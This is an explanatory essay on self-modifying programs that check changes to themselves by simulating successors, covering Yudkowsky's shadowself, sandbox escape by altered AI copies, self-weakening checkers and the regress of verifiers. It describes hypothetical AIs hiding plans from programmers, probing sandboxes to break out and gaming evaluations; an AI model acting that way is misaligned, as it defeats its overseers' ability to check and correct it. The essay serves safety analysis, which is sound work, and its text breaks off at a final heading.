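# Checking a program's changes to itself by simulating its successor, and the regress of checkers

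## What does it mean for a program to check a change to itself?

A self-modifying program rewrites its own code. Early programmers let programs alter their instructions while running, as an alternative to writing out "if this, then that" branches (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Virus writers use self-modification to hide a virus from detection software without changing its underlying algorithm. Self-modification is harder to get right when a program rewrites itself to work better, because the new version may rewrite itself in turn, and an error in one version can pass to all the later ones. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether anyone can be sure that such systems will behave as intended "even after many generations of self-improvement". An obvious precaution is for the program to check each change before adopting it.

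A program can check a change to itself because programs are text. One program can read, edit or run the text of another, and that text can be a copy of its own. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) represents this mathematically by identifying each program with a natural number *p*, since any finite string of bits encodes one. It writes φ<sub>p</sub> for the function that the program computes. The value φ<sub>p</sub>(*x*) is the program's output on input *x*, which may not exist for some inputs because the program may run forever.

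A *self-modification* is a change that a program makes to its own code, including the code that decides on changes. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reserves it for changes of form, such as a virus disguising its code. It calls changes that make a program better "self-improvement" and changes that make a program better at improving itself "recursive self-improvement". The broad sense covers all three, but it excludes ordinary programming work, even when a program does it. For example, a coding assistant that repairs a customer's website changes the website's code but not its own, so it will handle the next job the same way. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether a change persistently alters how the system solves later tasks.

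The *successor* is the program that would run after the change. Yampolskiy points out that little of the original source code may remain after enough rewriting, so it becomes unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests thinking of the system as building a different system that serves the same goals better, and "successor" is a suitable word for that new system. The *checker* is the part of the program that accepts or rejects a proposed change.

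### The loop

Most designs follow the same cycle:

1. **Propose.** Some part of the running program writes down a change. Formally this can be a list of edits, each of which names a place in the code, a number of symbols to remove there and a string to put in. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that such a list is data and does nothing by itself.
2. **Build.** An editing routine applies the list to a copy of the code. The result is the successor. The original is still in charge.
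3. **Check.** The checker examines the successor and returns a verdict.
4. **Switch or stay.** If the verdict is "accept", the successor takes over and the cycle begins again with the successor as the current program. Otherwise the old program carries on.

Moser and colleagues write the checker as a function *V*(*p*, *q*), which equals 1 if program *q* should replace program *p* and 0 otherwise. They require *V* to halt on every pair, because a check that never finishes returns no result. Their definition covers both a test suite (a fixed set of trial tasks with known right answers) and a second AI model that scores the proposed change.

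Researchers already run roughly this kind of loop. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrapped a language model in editable Python code and let the code rewrite itself. In each round, the software picks one or more parent programs from an archive, has each produce a modified version of itself, and scores the child on a set of tasks. In the coding experiments, a child first attempts ten exercises and goes on to fifty more only if it solves over 40 per cent of the ten. Every child that compiles enters the archive with its score, so no version strictly replaces another. A program with a poor score stays in the archive but is less likely to become a parent.

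### A faster planner and a faster checker

An invented program, the scheduler, plans weekly shifts for the nurses of a clinic. Its stated goal is that every shift has a nurse and that no nurse works two shifts in a row. One part of it, the planner, draws up the timetables and, in idle hours, drafts changes to the scheduler's code. Another part, the checker, keeps 200 past weeks on file. When a draft arrives, the checker has the successor, which is the scheduler with the change made, plan all 200 weeks, and then checks the timetables for faults. It accepts the change if it finds no faults and the changed part runs faster than before.

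The first draft is a new planner that plans a week in one minute instead of ten. The checker runs it on the 200 weeks on file, finds no faults in the timetables, and accepts the change. The new planner may still leave a gap in some week unlike any on file, but the trial did run the code that changed. The new planner will probably also draft different changes from the old one, and the same checker will still check every one.

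The second draft is a new checker that saves time by trying only 20 of the 200 weeks, those with the shortest staff lists. The old checker has the successor plan all 200 weeks, as usual. The planner has not changed, so the timetables are the same as before and have no faults. The new checker is also faster, and the old one accepts it, even though none of the timetables depended on the code that the draft changed.

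The damage shows up in the third draft, an even faster planner that leaves gaps whenever the clinic has more than thirty nurses. The old checker would have found those gaps in its 200 weeks. The new one tries 20 weeks with short staff lists, finds nothing wrong, and accepts the draft.

So the second proposal is a different kind of change from the first. The checker can compare a planner's timetables with the goal, but a new checker produces verdicts on other programs, most of which nobody has written yet, and whether a verdict is right depends on how those programs would behave. The old checker could have tried the new one on a few sample planners, some of them faulty, and compared the verdicts. That would have exposed this weakness if one of the samples failed only with long staff lists. Adopting the second draft also removes the old checker, which was the only part of the scheduler able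 to catch the third.

Builders of current systems also treat the two sorts of change differently. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the self-modifying agent's instructions forbid it to touch tests or evaluation infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues let their programs rewrite the procedure that proposes changes but kept the evaluator and task data out of reach, partly to prevent the programs from gaming the evaluation.

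### Inspecting, running and proving

A checker can examine a successor in three ways. The first is to inspect the code without running it. Programmers do this with tools called static analysers, which can find, for example, instructions that no run of the program could reach. In the scheduler's case, comparing the two checkers' code would have shown at once that 200 had become 20. Inspection is quick and needs no trial data, but a tool that looks for known patterns catches only what its designers foresaw, because there are endless ways to write the same behaviour and changing one symbol can alter everything a program does. Code that rewrites itself is especially hard to inspect. Amin notes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that in some programming languages the meaning of the instructions can change during a run.

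The checker can instead run the successor, as the scheduler does, usually in an isolated environment where a fault does no harm. The run needs a time limit because the successor might never stop. A version that a program simulates to learn how it would behave is called a *shadow*, after Eliezer Yudkowsky's word "shadowself". A run gives direct evidence of behaviour, including behaviour that no reader of the code would have predicted, but only on the inputs the checker tries and for as long as the run lasts.

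The remaining way is to prove something about the successor, for instance that the new planner finds a faultless timetable for *every* possible staff list that allows one. No number of trial weeks could establish that. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites its code only once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful, and Amin proposes that self-modifications should carry proofs. Such proofs are hard to find. Yampolskiy divides proposals for recursive self-improvement into systems that search all source texts up to some length for a provable improvement, which he considers infeasible in practice, and systems with enough scientific skill to engineer and test their own replacements. He also reports Nivel and Thórisson's view that a program can program itself only by experiment, because proofs of correctness are intractable.

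### Sound and complete checkers

A checker can go wrong by accepting a bad change or by rejecting a good one. A *sound* checker never accepts a change that fails the standard. A *complete* checker never rejects a change that meets it. Moser and colleagues take "the successor is strictly better" as the standard. They write *J*(*p*) for the true quality of program *p*, a quantity that may be impossible to compute, and define the two properties for all programs *p* and *q*:

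- *V* is sound if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).
- *V* is complete if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A checker that rejects everything is sound because it never accepts anything bad. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, compares such a checker to a bank that guards against fraud by refusing every card payment. A checker that accepts everything is complete because it never rejects anything good. Moser and colleagues prove that no checker that always halts can be both sound and complete for unrestricted programs.

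An imperfect checker can still be measured by counting its correct and incorrect decisions. Suppose the planner drafts ten changes, six of them good, and the checker accepts four of the good ones but rejects the other two along with all four bad ones. Meyer defines a checker's precision as the share of its rejections that were deserved, which here is four out of six. These ten decisions do not prove that the checker is sound, because soundness is a claim about every possible pair of programs.

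Meyer holds that a checker that must give up either soundness or completeness should generally give up completeness, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed error. He adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. The case for soundness looks even stronger for self-modification, because a wrongly accepted change may replace the checker itself, while a wrongly rejected one leaves the program as it was, and a better draft may come later.

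Soundness and completeness also depend on the standard, which people choose. Meyer's example is a tool that wrongly labels some code as unreachable. If the tool only warns programmers about untidy code, the mistake is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. If it deletes unreachable code automatically, the same mistake removes instructions that the program needs, and the tool is unsound.

Whether the old checker was right to accept the scheduler's second draft depends on the standard. If the successor's own planner only has to make faultless timetables, the checker was right, because the planner was the same as before. But accepting the draft was a mistake if the successor has to go on making faultless timetables through all the changes it later adopts. The second standard matters to the clinic, and the 200 trial weeks tested only the first.

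### Formal theories and proofs

Checking by proof requires an exact definition of proof. A *formal theory* consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules of inference for deriving further statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A *proof* is then a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A *proof checker* is a program that tests each statement in the list. Testing them takes no insight into the subject, and the checker always finishes, although the search for a proof may never end.

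The standard theory of whole numbers is *Peano arithmetic*. Its axioms describe zero, adding one (written with a dash, so that 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), addition and multiplication. Two of them are *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + *y*′ = (*x* + *y*)′. The second gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting 0′ for 0′ + 0 then gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″, which proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

Peano arithmetic also has the principle of induction: if a statement holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Each formula of the language has its own induction axiom, so there are infinitely many, but a machine can easily recognise them. Induction lets a finite proof cover infinitely many cases. Because we can code programs as numbers, arithmetic can express claims about programs, such as that a certain planner never leaves a gap.

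Logicians use "successor" and "complete" in other senses. In arithmetic, the successor of a number is that number plus one. A complete theory proves, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation, whereas a complete checker is one that rejects no good changes.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement. Suppose a theory proves both *A* and not-*A*, and let *B* be any statement. From *A* it follows that *A* or *B* holds, and since not-*A* also holds, *B* must hold. If the scheduler's checker accepted changes based on proofs in an inconsistent theory, there would be a proof that the planner that leaves gaps leaves none, and the proof checker would find no error in it.

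## What was Yudkowsky's "shadowself"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the shadowself in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as a way for an AI to work out how a damaged or hostile version of itself would think, without running that version. He wrote the book for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and do not harm them, and much of the book is about keeping an AI Friendly while it rewrites itself. The shadowself takes up about one of the book's nearly 280 pages.

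The book began as part of *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which presented a half-finished design for "seed AIs". In a notice for a later edition, Yudkowsky explained that a seed AI can understand and rewrite its own source code. By the time the Singularity Institute circulated the part on Friendliness for comment in April 2001, it was more than twice as long as the rest of the document. It became a separate work a month later.

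### Wisdom tournaments

The shadowself is part of an exercise that Yudkowsky calls a wisdom tournament. He argues that people gained much of their wisdom by correcting their faults. They invented science to correct beliefs distorted by politics and authority, and they developed much of moral philosophy to correct selfishness. An AI without those faults would never have needed the corrections, so it might lack habits of thought that would protect it from unforeseen errors.

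He also thought that testing an AI on problems its programmers had prepared it for would show them little about how it would handle a surprise. The surprises that worried him most were discoveries that overturn a mind's whole moral philosophy, which he calls "philosophy-breakers". He writes that he had been through several himself and remained altruistic, although nobody had prepared him for them. He wanted at least that much confidence in an AI. He suggested two methods, which were to have the AI study whatever in his own mind had carried him through and acquire at least as much of it, and to use the tournament.

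In a tournament, the AI takes a problem it can already solve and asks what would have happened if it had met the problem without the relevant knowledge, skills or safeguards. If it would have failed, it looks for a change to itself that would have let it succeed. The change must be general, because otherwise the AI could just store the answer. Yudkowsky's test of generality is that the change may contain no more advance knowledge of the answer than the programmer had when first solving the problem. An AI has an advantage over people because it can suppress its memory of a solution and solve the same problem repeatedly, looking for a different method each time.

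His list of possible handicaps includes unreliable simulated hardware, random changes to the software, false information about facts and ethics, situations in which a good end seems to justify bad means, and an instinct to kill and destroy. He thought tournaments that impair only the AI's reasoning posed little threat, even for a young AI, but that tournaments that alter its goals should wait until the AI knows itself well enough to imagine exactly what it would do with a different design.

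### The danger of running an altered copy

Yudkowsky considered it "vastly unsafe" to hold a tournament in the obvious way, by making an altered copy of the AI and running it. Running a copy to find out what the AI would do with an instinct to kill, for example, creates a program that has both the AI's abilities and that instinct. He objected that running the copy in an isolated environment, or sandbox, would leave the hostile AI just as real, with one small barrier in its way. He thought any simulation in which the imagined AI runs more or less on its own carried the same threat.

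The nurse scheduler could run its successors without this worry, because a faulty trial timetable harms nobody. A sandbox contains such faults well because the program isn't trying to get out. But the altered AI in a tournament might look for weaknesses in the sandbox, and it would be about as good at finding them as the AI that built the sandbox.

### Thoughts of a separate type

Yudkowsky was "not quite sure" how to get around this problem and offered the shadowself only as his best idea so far. The AI keeps the shadow's concepts and mental images alongside its own, without starting a second program, and gives them a different programmatic type. In programming, a type is a label on a piece of data that determines what a program may do with it, so a program can multiply two numbers but not two names. He did not work out the details, but presumably the parts of the AI that turn goals into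 actions would accept only goals of the real type. The AI could then examine a virtual goal without any risk of carrying it out.

Suppose the AI wants to know how it would behave if it believed its programmers were lying to it. It creates a virtual belief that they are lying and keeps its real belief that they are honest. It then works out what would follow from the virtual belief and labels each result as virtual. One result might be "I should hide my plans from them". The AI reacts to this thought with its real beliefs and goals, so it recognises a plan to deceive and learns that one false belief would be enough to produce it. It can then look for a habit of reasoning that would have stopped the plan from forming.

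The AI can see all of the shadow's thoughts without revealing any of its own. This lets it catch trouble earlier than the owner of a sandbox could by watching for forbidden actions. If the shadow forms the goal of "breaking out", "becoming real" or influencing the true AI, the AI can stop the exercise or repair the shadow before the shadow acts on that goal.

Shadowing still resembles running a copy, because the real AI has to go through many of the same reasoning steps to predict accurately what the altered AI would think. The added safety comes from the labels and the supervision, and a mistake in either could bring the danger back. For instance, a routine that loses the label when it copies a thought would turn a virtual goal into a real one. Supervision also limits what the AI can learn, because once the AI stops a shadow, it doesn't find out what the shadow would have done next. The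 supervisor is also the AI itself, so if its own goals are already faulty, it may see nothing wrong with a shadow that has the same fault.

### Precautions

Yudkowsky added that, as a precaution, the AI should shadow only part of its altered personality if that is enough to answer the question. It can also remove all the shadow's knowledge of how shadowing works, to make it harder for the shadow to recognise its situation and look for a way out.

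The main precaution is a margin of error. The AI estimates how bad the situation could get, then builds one layer of safeguards for problems twice that bad and a second layer for problems ten times that bad. If it expects a shadow to produce at most five dangerous plans in a session, the first layer should cope with ten and the second with fifty. The AI treats the first layer as if it were the only one, and that layer should be strong enough never to fail. If it does fail, the second layer should prevent any harm, but Yudkowsky would take the failure as a signal to give up wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently.

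The second layer therefore also makes it possible to survive a failure of the first and learn from it. But the strength of each layer is a multiple of the same estimate of the danger. If the real danger is twenty times as bad as the AI expected, neither layer is strong enough, and the first failure may not be survivable.

### How the AI would judge real changes

The shadowself was a tool for learning from imagined failures. For real self-modifications, Yudkowsky relied mainly on the AI's understanding of its own design, which he called its self-image. He did not present the shadowself as the test that these changes had to pass.

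A self-modifying AI may remove any part of its code that seems useless. A feature will therefore last through many rounds of changes only if the AI's self-image includes it, along with a reason why it serves the AI's present goals. In Yudkowsky's example, someone replaces an AI's fast sorting routine with a slow one and deletes all memory of the fast one. The AI would eventually invent a fast one again, because its goals would still favor having one. He hoped that an AI with the goal of being Friendly would maintain its safeguards for the same reason. The scheduler had no such self-image. If it had recorded the purpose of its 200 trial weeks, it could have detected that the new checker would defeat that purpose.

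Recording a feature's purpose helps only if the AI can tell when a change would defeat that purpose, so the AI also has to predict the effects of changes. Yudkowsky discusses this in connection with Eurisko, an early self-modifying program in which one rule earned a high rating by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries. He thought a moderately mature AI could foresee that such a change would be bad. His rule is to treat any change whose description explicitly refers to the goal system as possibly problematic. An AI too limited to predict the consequences of such a change should not make it, but can begin to allow some of these changes as its predictions improve. He added that the AI should look especially far ahead when deciding whether to change its goals, and should never decide this out of habit.

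### Two-stage screening of mutations

Yudkowsky came closest to a numerical test for real changes when he discussed directed evolution, in which an AI makes many copies of itself, changes them at random, tests them and breeds from the best. He thought this was an ineffective way to build an AI and less safe than deliberate self-modification, but expected that someone might try it. The danger is that evolution keeps only what improves the test results. If the test is playing chess, random changes will gradually replace everything that doesn't help the AI win, including its concern for people.

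His remedy was to screen each mutation for harm in advance. A first screening would use a tenth of the computing capacity and should be enough to catch every harmful mutation. A second would use the full capacity. He argued that this much computation would be acceptable because the usual proposals already involve simulating the whole AI for every mutation. If the second screening caught something the first missed, the AI should treat the event as a mock catastrophe and abandon the whole scheme.

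The argument rests on Yudkowsky's guess that most harmful mutations would be blatant, and that the harder they were to detect, the rarer they would be. On that assumption, about a thousand would pass the first screening and fail the second for every one that passed both. So if the second screening never catches anything, it is very unlikely that a harmful mutation has passed both.

This works only if the second screening catches nearly everything that the first one misses. Extra computing power helps with harms that are hard to calculate, but not with harms that the AI fails to recognise as harm. A mutation that caused such a harm would pass both screenings, and the record would look the same as if there had been no harmful mutations. As a partial remedy, Yudkowsky suggested keeping versions of the original AI, with its original goals, to watch for problems that develop over time.

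### His later view

In a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would really have done. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build such a system. He had noticed the problem of making an AI Friendly by 2001, but he continued because he did not feel that failure could really happen. He had constructed careful arguments for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He concluded that only a rule against proceeding until he knew positively that it was safe could have saved him.

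The essay does not mention the shadowself, but its rule is stricter than the 2001 precautions. Safeguards for problems ten times as bad as the AI expects still depend on what it expects, and it might form that expectation without understanding the danger.

### From shadows to a regress

The regress Yudkowsky described in the book concerns prohibitions. If programmers impose a rule that the AI's own goals don't support, a more intelligent AI may find a way around it. They then need a second rule to protect the first, and quite possibly a third to protect the second. He wanted to avoid this by building an AI that wants to be Friendly and protects its own goals. The goal system would then be judging itself. He thought some circularity like this might be unavoidable, and accepted it as long as the goal system passes its own test.

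Yudkowsky's account of wisdom tournaments does not consider a shadow that runs its own shadow. The question hardly arises there, because the AI does not intend to become the version it imagines, and a shadow that knows nothing about shadowing has no reason to try it. The regress of checkers appears when a program instead uses shadows to decide which successor to adopt. A successor will have to judge later changes, and it may do so by simulating them. If the program removes the successor's checker from the shadow, the simulation won't show how the successor would judge those changes. If it leaves the checker in, the shadow has to simulate further programs, some of which will have checkers too.

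## Why does checking by simulation lead to a regress?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last one, in which each member leads to the next. A program that checks its own changes can start three such series. In *nested simulation*, the simulated successor runs a simulation of its own, so a single check may never finish. In *succession*, each successor the program adopts over its lifetime checks the next change, and mistakes build up. In *justification*, anyone who relies on a verdict needs a reason to trust the checker that gave it, then a reason to trust the source of that reason, and so on. These regresses are easy to confuse because all of them raise the question of who checks the checker, but they cause different problems and have different remedies.

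### Nested simulation

The 20-week checker passed the scheduler's trials because they leave out the successor's idle hours, when it would draft and check changes of its own. A more faithful trial would include those hours. The shadow might then draft the planner that leaves gaps, test it on its 20 weeks, and adopt it. The old checker could then have the shadow's new version plan all 200 weeks, and find the gaps.

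This works only if the shadow happens to draft a planner that exposes the weakness. It also doesn't settle when to stop simulating. The shadow's new version can change itself in its own idle hours, and a fault may appear only in that next change. If every trial has to be as faithful as the first, every shadow has to run another shadow inside it.

A short formula gives the cost. Let *W* be the work that one level does on its own, *C* the full cost of the check at that level, and *C*′ the full cost of the next level down. Let *s* be the overhead of simulation, meaning the number of steps the outer program spends on each step of the inner one. Then

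*C* = *W* + *sC*′.

If every level does the same amount of work, the total is *W* + *sW* + *s*²*W* and so on, with one term for each level.

Suppose *W* is one hour and *s* is 2. The outermost program's own work takes one hour, the first nested level takes two, the next takes four, and the tenth takes 1,024. Together they take 2,047 hours, or about 85 days, and the innermost level accounts for half of that. Without a limit on depth the cost is infinite. The result depends heavily on *s*:

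| Overhead *s* | Cost with ten nested levels | Cost with no limit on depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,047*W* | infinite |
| 1 | 11*W* | infinite |
| 1/2 | just under 2*W* | 2*W* |

Whenever *s* is below 1, the endless sum has a finite total, *W*/(1 − *s*). But a simulation that carries out every one of the shadow's instructions needs at least one step for each, so its overhead cannot fall below 1. A shadow that takes half as much work as the program it stands for must leave something out. If each level tries half as many weeks as the level above it, starting with 100, then 50, then 25, less than one week is left by the eighth nested level. An endless series of real checks therefore can't be done within the finite total of 2*W*. If the omitted weeks are the ones with long staff lists, the abridged shadow also has the same weakness as the checker it was supposed to expose.

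Removing a shadow's knowledge of shadowing, as Yudkowsky suggested for safety, is an abridgement too, and it ends the nesting at the first level.

Most of the computing time goes to simulating simulators, so a program can avoid much of it without leaving anything out. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that one machine can follow a whole chain of self-revisions step by step, storing the current version of the improving program as ordinary data. The proof needs no fixed bound on the number of revisions. The scheduler could similarly run a program directly whenever a shadow calls it, so that each level incurs the overhead only once. Ten nested levels would then take 21 hours instead of 2,047. The simulation would still run forever if the chain of revisions never ended.

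### Stopping at random

Game theorists have run into the same problem with programs that simulate each other. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' code before it chooses a move. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program might simulate its opponent and cooperate only if the opponent cooperates. Such a program would never choose a move against a copy of itself, because each simulation would start another.

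*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a way to end the regress. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without simulating, and its answer passes back up through the levels. With ε = 0.1, there are nine nested simulations on average.

The method fails when each program has to run two simulations. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which they call a "hydra". The scheduler would have the same problem if each shadow tested two drafts. If a shadow stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs two more, the whole tree of simulations ends only about one time in nine. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having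 the program draw its depth at random before it simulates anything, and then give the simulated programs random numbers that place them closer to the end.

Overhead can also make the average amount of computation infinite, even though every run ends. With one simulation per level, *s* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the expected computation at each level is 1.8 times that at the level above. Deep runs are rare, but they take so much computation that the average is infinite.

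A random stop also means that the innermost program answers without checking. In the game this does little harm, since cooperating is a reasonable opening move. A checker has no equally good default. If the innermost shadow accepts its draft unchecked, the trial may show a mistake the successor would never make, and if it rejects the draft, the trial may miss a mistake the successor would make.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that players who can jointly and recursively simulate their situation are in effect playing the same game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. Each nested level in the scheduler's simulation likewise corresponds to a later time. The shadow's shadow is a program that the scheduler might become two changes from now. Ten nested levels therefore cover about ten changes, which is too few to reveal a fault that first appears in the twentieth.

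### Succession

Once the scheduler adopts a successor, the successor's checker starts judging real drafts. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) describes this with a simple model. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. To evaluate the first choice, one has to follow the policy in force at each later step, which depends on earlier choices. A change can therefore have good immediate effects but still be bad because of the later changes it leads to.

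Checking a succession of programs requires no nested simulations. The programs run one after another, so a hundred checks take about a hundred times as much computation as one. The danger is that mistakes accumulate. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on 0.1 per cent of changes, the chance that 100 verdicts in a row are all right is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. For 1,000 verdicts, it is about 37 per cent.

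These figures assume that each successor's checker is as good as the last. If the error rate instead grows by 5 per cent with each change, so that 0.1 per cent becomes 0.105 per cent after one change, it reaches about 12.5 per cent by the hundredth. The chance that all 100 changes go right then drops to about 7 per cent. If the rate shrinks by 5 per cent each time, the chance is about 98 per cent and stays there however many changes follow. A long succession can therefore still be likely to go right, but this depends heavily on whether the checkers get better or worse.

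These calculations are illustrative, not measurements of a real system, and they assume that errors are independent. Real errors would probably depend on each other. A wrongly accepted checker makes later errors more likely, as happened when the scheduler accepted the 20-week checker and then the planner that leaves gaps. Dependence can also make a run without errors more likely. If one checker in a thousand is always wrong and the others are never wrong, the average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but a run of 100 changes under one checker chosen at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of having no errors.

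The errors may also be hard to notice. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which the measured score rises at every step while the true quality falls.

### Justification

Justification is a problem even for a program that makes no further changes. The scheduler's first draft, the planner that takes one minute, passed because the checker found no faults in 200 timetables. The clinic might ask the programmer how she knows that the checker recognises a fault. She could answer that she tested it on timetables with known faults, and the clinic could then ask how she justifies her list of known faults.

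Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, calls this the infinite regress of verifiers and collects several statements of it. The mathematician Cristian Calude and his co-authors observed that if a person or computer checking a proof can make a mistake, someone has to check the check, and that eventually there is nobody left to do so. James Fetzer raised the same problem for programs that verify other programs. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking keeps raising the probability of correctness but never makes it certain. He adds that the last checker in the chain is usually a single human being, whose workings nobody can verify.

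Adding checkers raises the probability of catching a fault only if they fail in different ways. If each of three checkers misses one fault in ten, independently of the others, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. If all three simulate the same 200 weeks, the second and third may add nothing.

Having more capable supervisors do the checking doesn't remove the problem either. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a finite tower of self-modifying supervisors always has an uncertified one at the top.

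Philosophers have studied the same pattern in the justification of beliefs. A belief needs a reason, the reason needs a further reason, and so on. Many philosophers since Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic, have thought this cannot continue forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three possible answers, and each has a counterpart for checkers.

With a **foundation**, some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, and all others rest on them. The counterpart is a checker that people trust without further proof, which Yampolskiy calls an "axiomatically correct verifier". For the clinic, it might be a short routine that looks for unfilled shifts and for nurses working two shifts in a row. A person can read such a routine in a few minutes, so trusting it is more reasonable than trusting an entire scheduler. But if the trusted checker has a fault, there is no deeper checker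 to reveal it. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, notes that even proof-checking software may be defective and that a formal description may not match reality. He still considers proofs useful, but would keep testing as well.

A checker might verify itself, which would make the checking circular. Yampolskiy objects that an error in the checker could make it report that it is correct. The 20-week checker would find nothing wrong with a copy of itself, because it would test the copy on the same 20 weeks.

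Philosophers who defend circular justification usually defend a less direct kind. Laurence BonJour held that a system of beliefs is justified by how well its parts fit together, and a single belief by belonging to such a system. On this view, the clinic could trust several different checks, such as trial runs, code inspection and nurses' reports, because they agree. Their agreement is good evidence if the checks are independent, but not if they share a fault.

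Yudkowsky argued that a mind can protect its own goals without circular reasoning, because the content of a goal is distinct from the way a program stores it. Justifying a goal by that same goal is circular, but using the goal as a reason to keep its stored form intact is not. His example is a person who can refuse a lobotomy because they value intelligence, even though their frontal lobes take part in the decision. This answers the charge that the goal justifies itself, but it doesn't show that the decision is reliable, because frontal lobes that were already damaged would take part in it too.

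A few philosophers, called infinitists, accept that chains of reasons go on forever. The usual objection is that each reason only borrows its support from the next. The encyclopedia compares this to a woman who borrows a bag of sugar from a neighbour, who borrowed it from another, and so on without end, so that she has a bag of sugar and nobody in the chain is short of one.

The infinitist Peter Klein replies that one belief can support another just by making it more probable, whether or not anything supports the first belief. *A mathematical theory of truth and an application to the regress problem* (2013) goes further and gives formal conditions under which an endless chain justifies its first member, including that all the later statements in the chain are true. For checkers, this would require infinitely many of them to be right, which the clinic can't establish one by one.

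### When a regress does harm

An endless series can be harmless. In Peano arithmetic, every number is followed by another, and few people consider this a problem. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several reasons, and that some are bad only because they require more things to exist than a simpler theory would. Three tests from the philosophical literature for whether a regress is vicious are especially useful for checkers.

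One test of a regress is whether something that must be finite would have to contain the whole series. Nested simulation fails this test because a computer has to finish the check before it can act on the result. An endless series of simulations is otherwise no more contradictory than the endless series of numbers.

Succession and justification also differ in the direction of dependence. A series that starts from something secure and builds on it is usually harmless, even if it never ends. Succession is a series of this kind, because the first program exists and works before any of its successors do. A bad hundredth successor doesn't undo the work of the first ninety-nine. Justification runs the other way, because the first verdict depends on everything later in the chain.

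The remaining test is whether each member gets the property in question from the next. The philosopher Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each active only if the next one makes it active. Either all are active or none are, and nothing in the row determines which. An endless row of checkers, each trustworthy only because the next one is, would be in the same position. Anyone who asked about a particular checker would get an answer, but the answers would be the same whether all the checkers were good or all were bad.

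The regress of justification is therefore harmful if a checker's verdict is not evidence until another checker has approved it. That assumption can be challenged, because a checker can be reliable before anyone has shown that it is. If the clinic's checker does recognise faults, its verdicts are good evidence about planners even if nobody has verified it. The clinic still wants to know whether its checker is reliable, and further tests can make it more confident, but it needs an endless series of tests only if it insists on certainty.

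### Which changes remove which regress

The regresses differ in what would end them. If the scheduler may change its planner but never its checker, it has much less need for nested simulation, because its successor will use the same checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions this kind of limit on which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Some need for nested simulation remains if a new planner might draft changes that exploit a weakness in the old checker. Succession also continues, although no change can weaken the checker. With a steady error rate of 0.1 per cent per change, a hundred changes still have about a one in ten chance of including a mistake.

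If the scheduler makes only one change, the problem of succession disappears. So does the problem of nested simulation, because the successor will never check a draft, and an accurate simulation of it doesn't have to check one either. But the clinic then gives up every later improvement. If the successor merely intends to make no more changes but still could, the trial has to cover that possibility, and both problems return.

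The most ambitious option is a single check that covers all later changes. It might establish that no series of changes could turn the scheduler into a program that leaves a shift empty. If the verdict is right, later errors cannot accumulate and the scheduler needs no nested simulations. But a finite trial covers only some of the possible futures, so this kind of check requires a general argument. *Paradoxes of rational agency* explains that this argument is hard to supply because an agent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make, which is much more than approving a single action. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far a reasoner can give such approval to a successor that reasons as it does.

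All three cases still require justification. If the checker never changes, someone still has to establish that it was good to begin with. A single change needs a correct verdict as much as the first of a hundred does. A check that covers all later changes needs the strongest justification, because if it is wrong, the scheduler may never check anything again.

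## What can running a successor establish?

A finite trial covers only some of a successor's possible futures, but engineers rely on finite trials for nearly everything they build, including bridges and web browsers. A program could likewise try a change on a copy of itself before adopting it.

### The case for testing a copy

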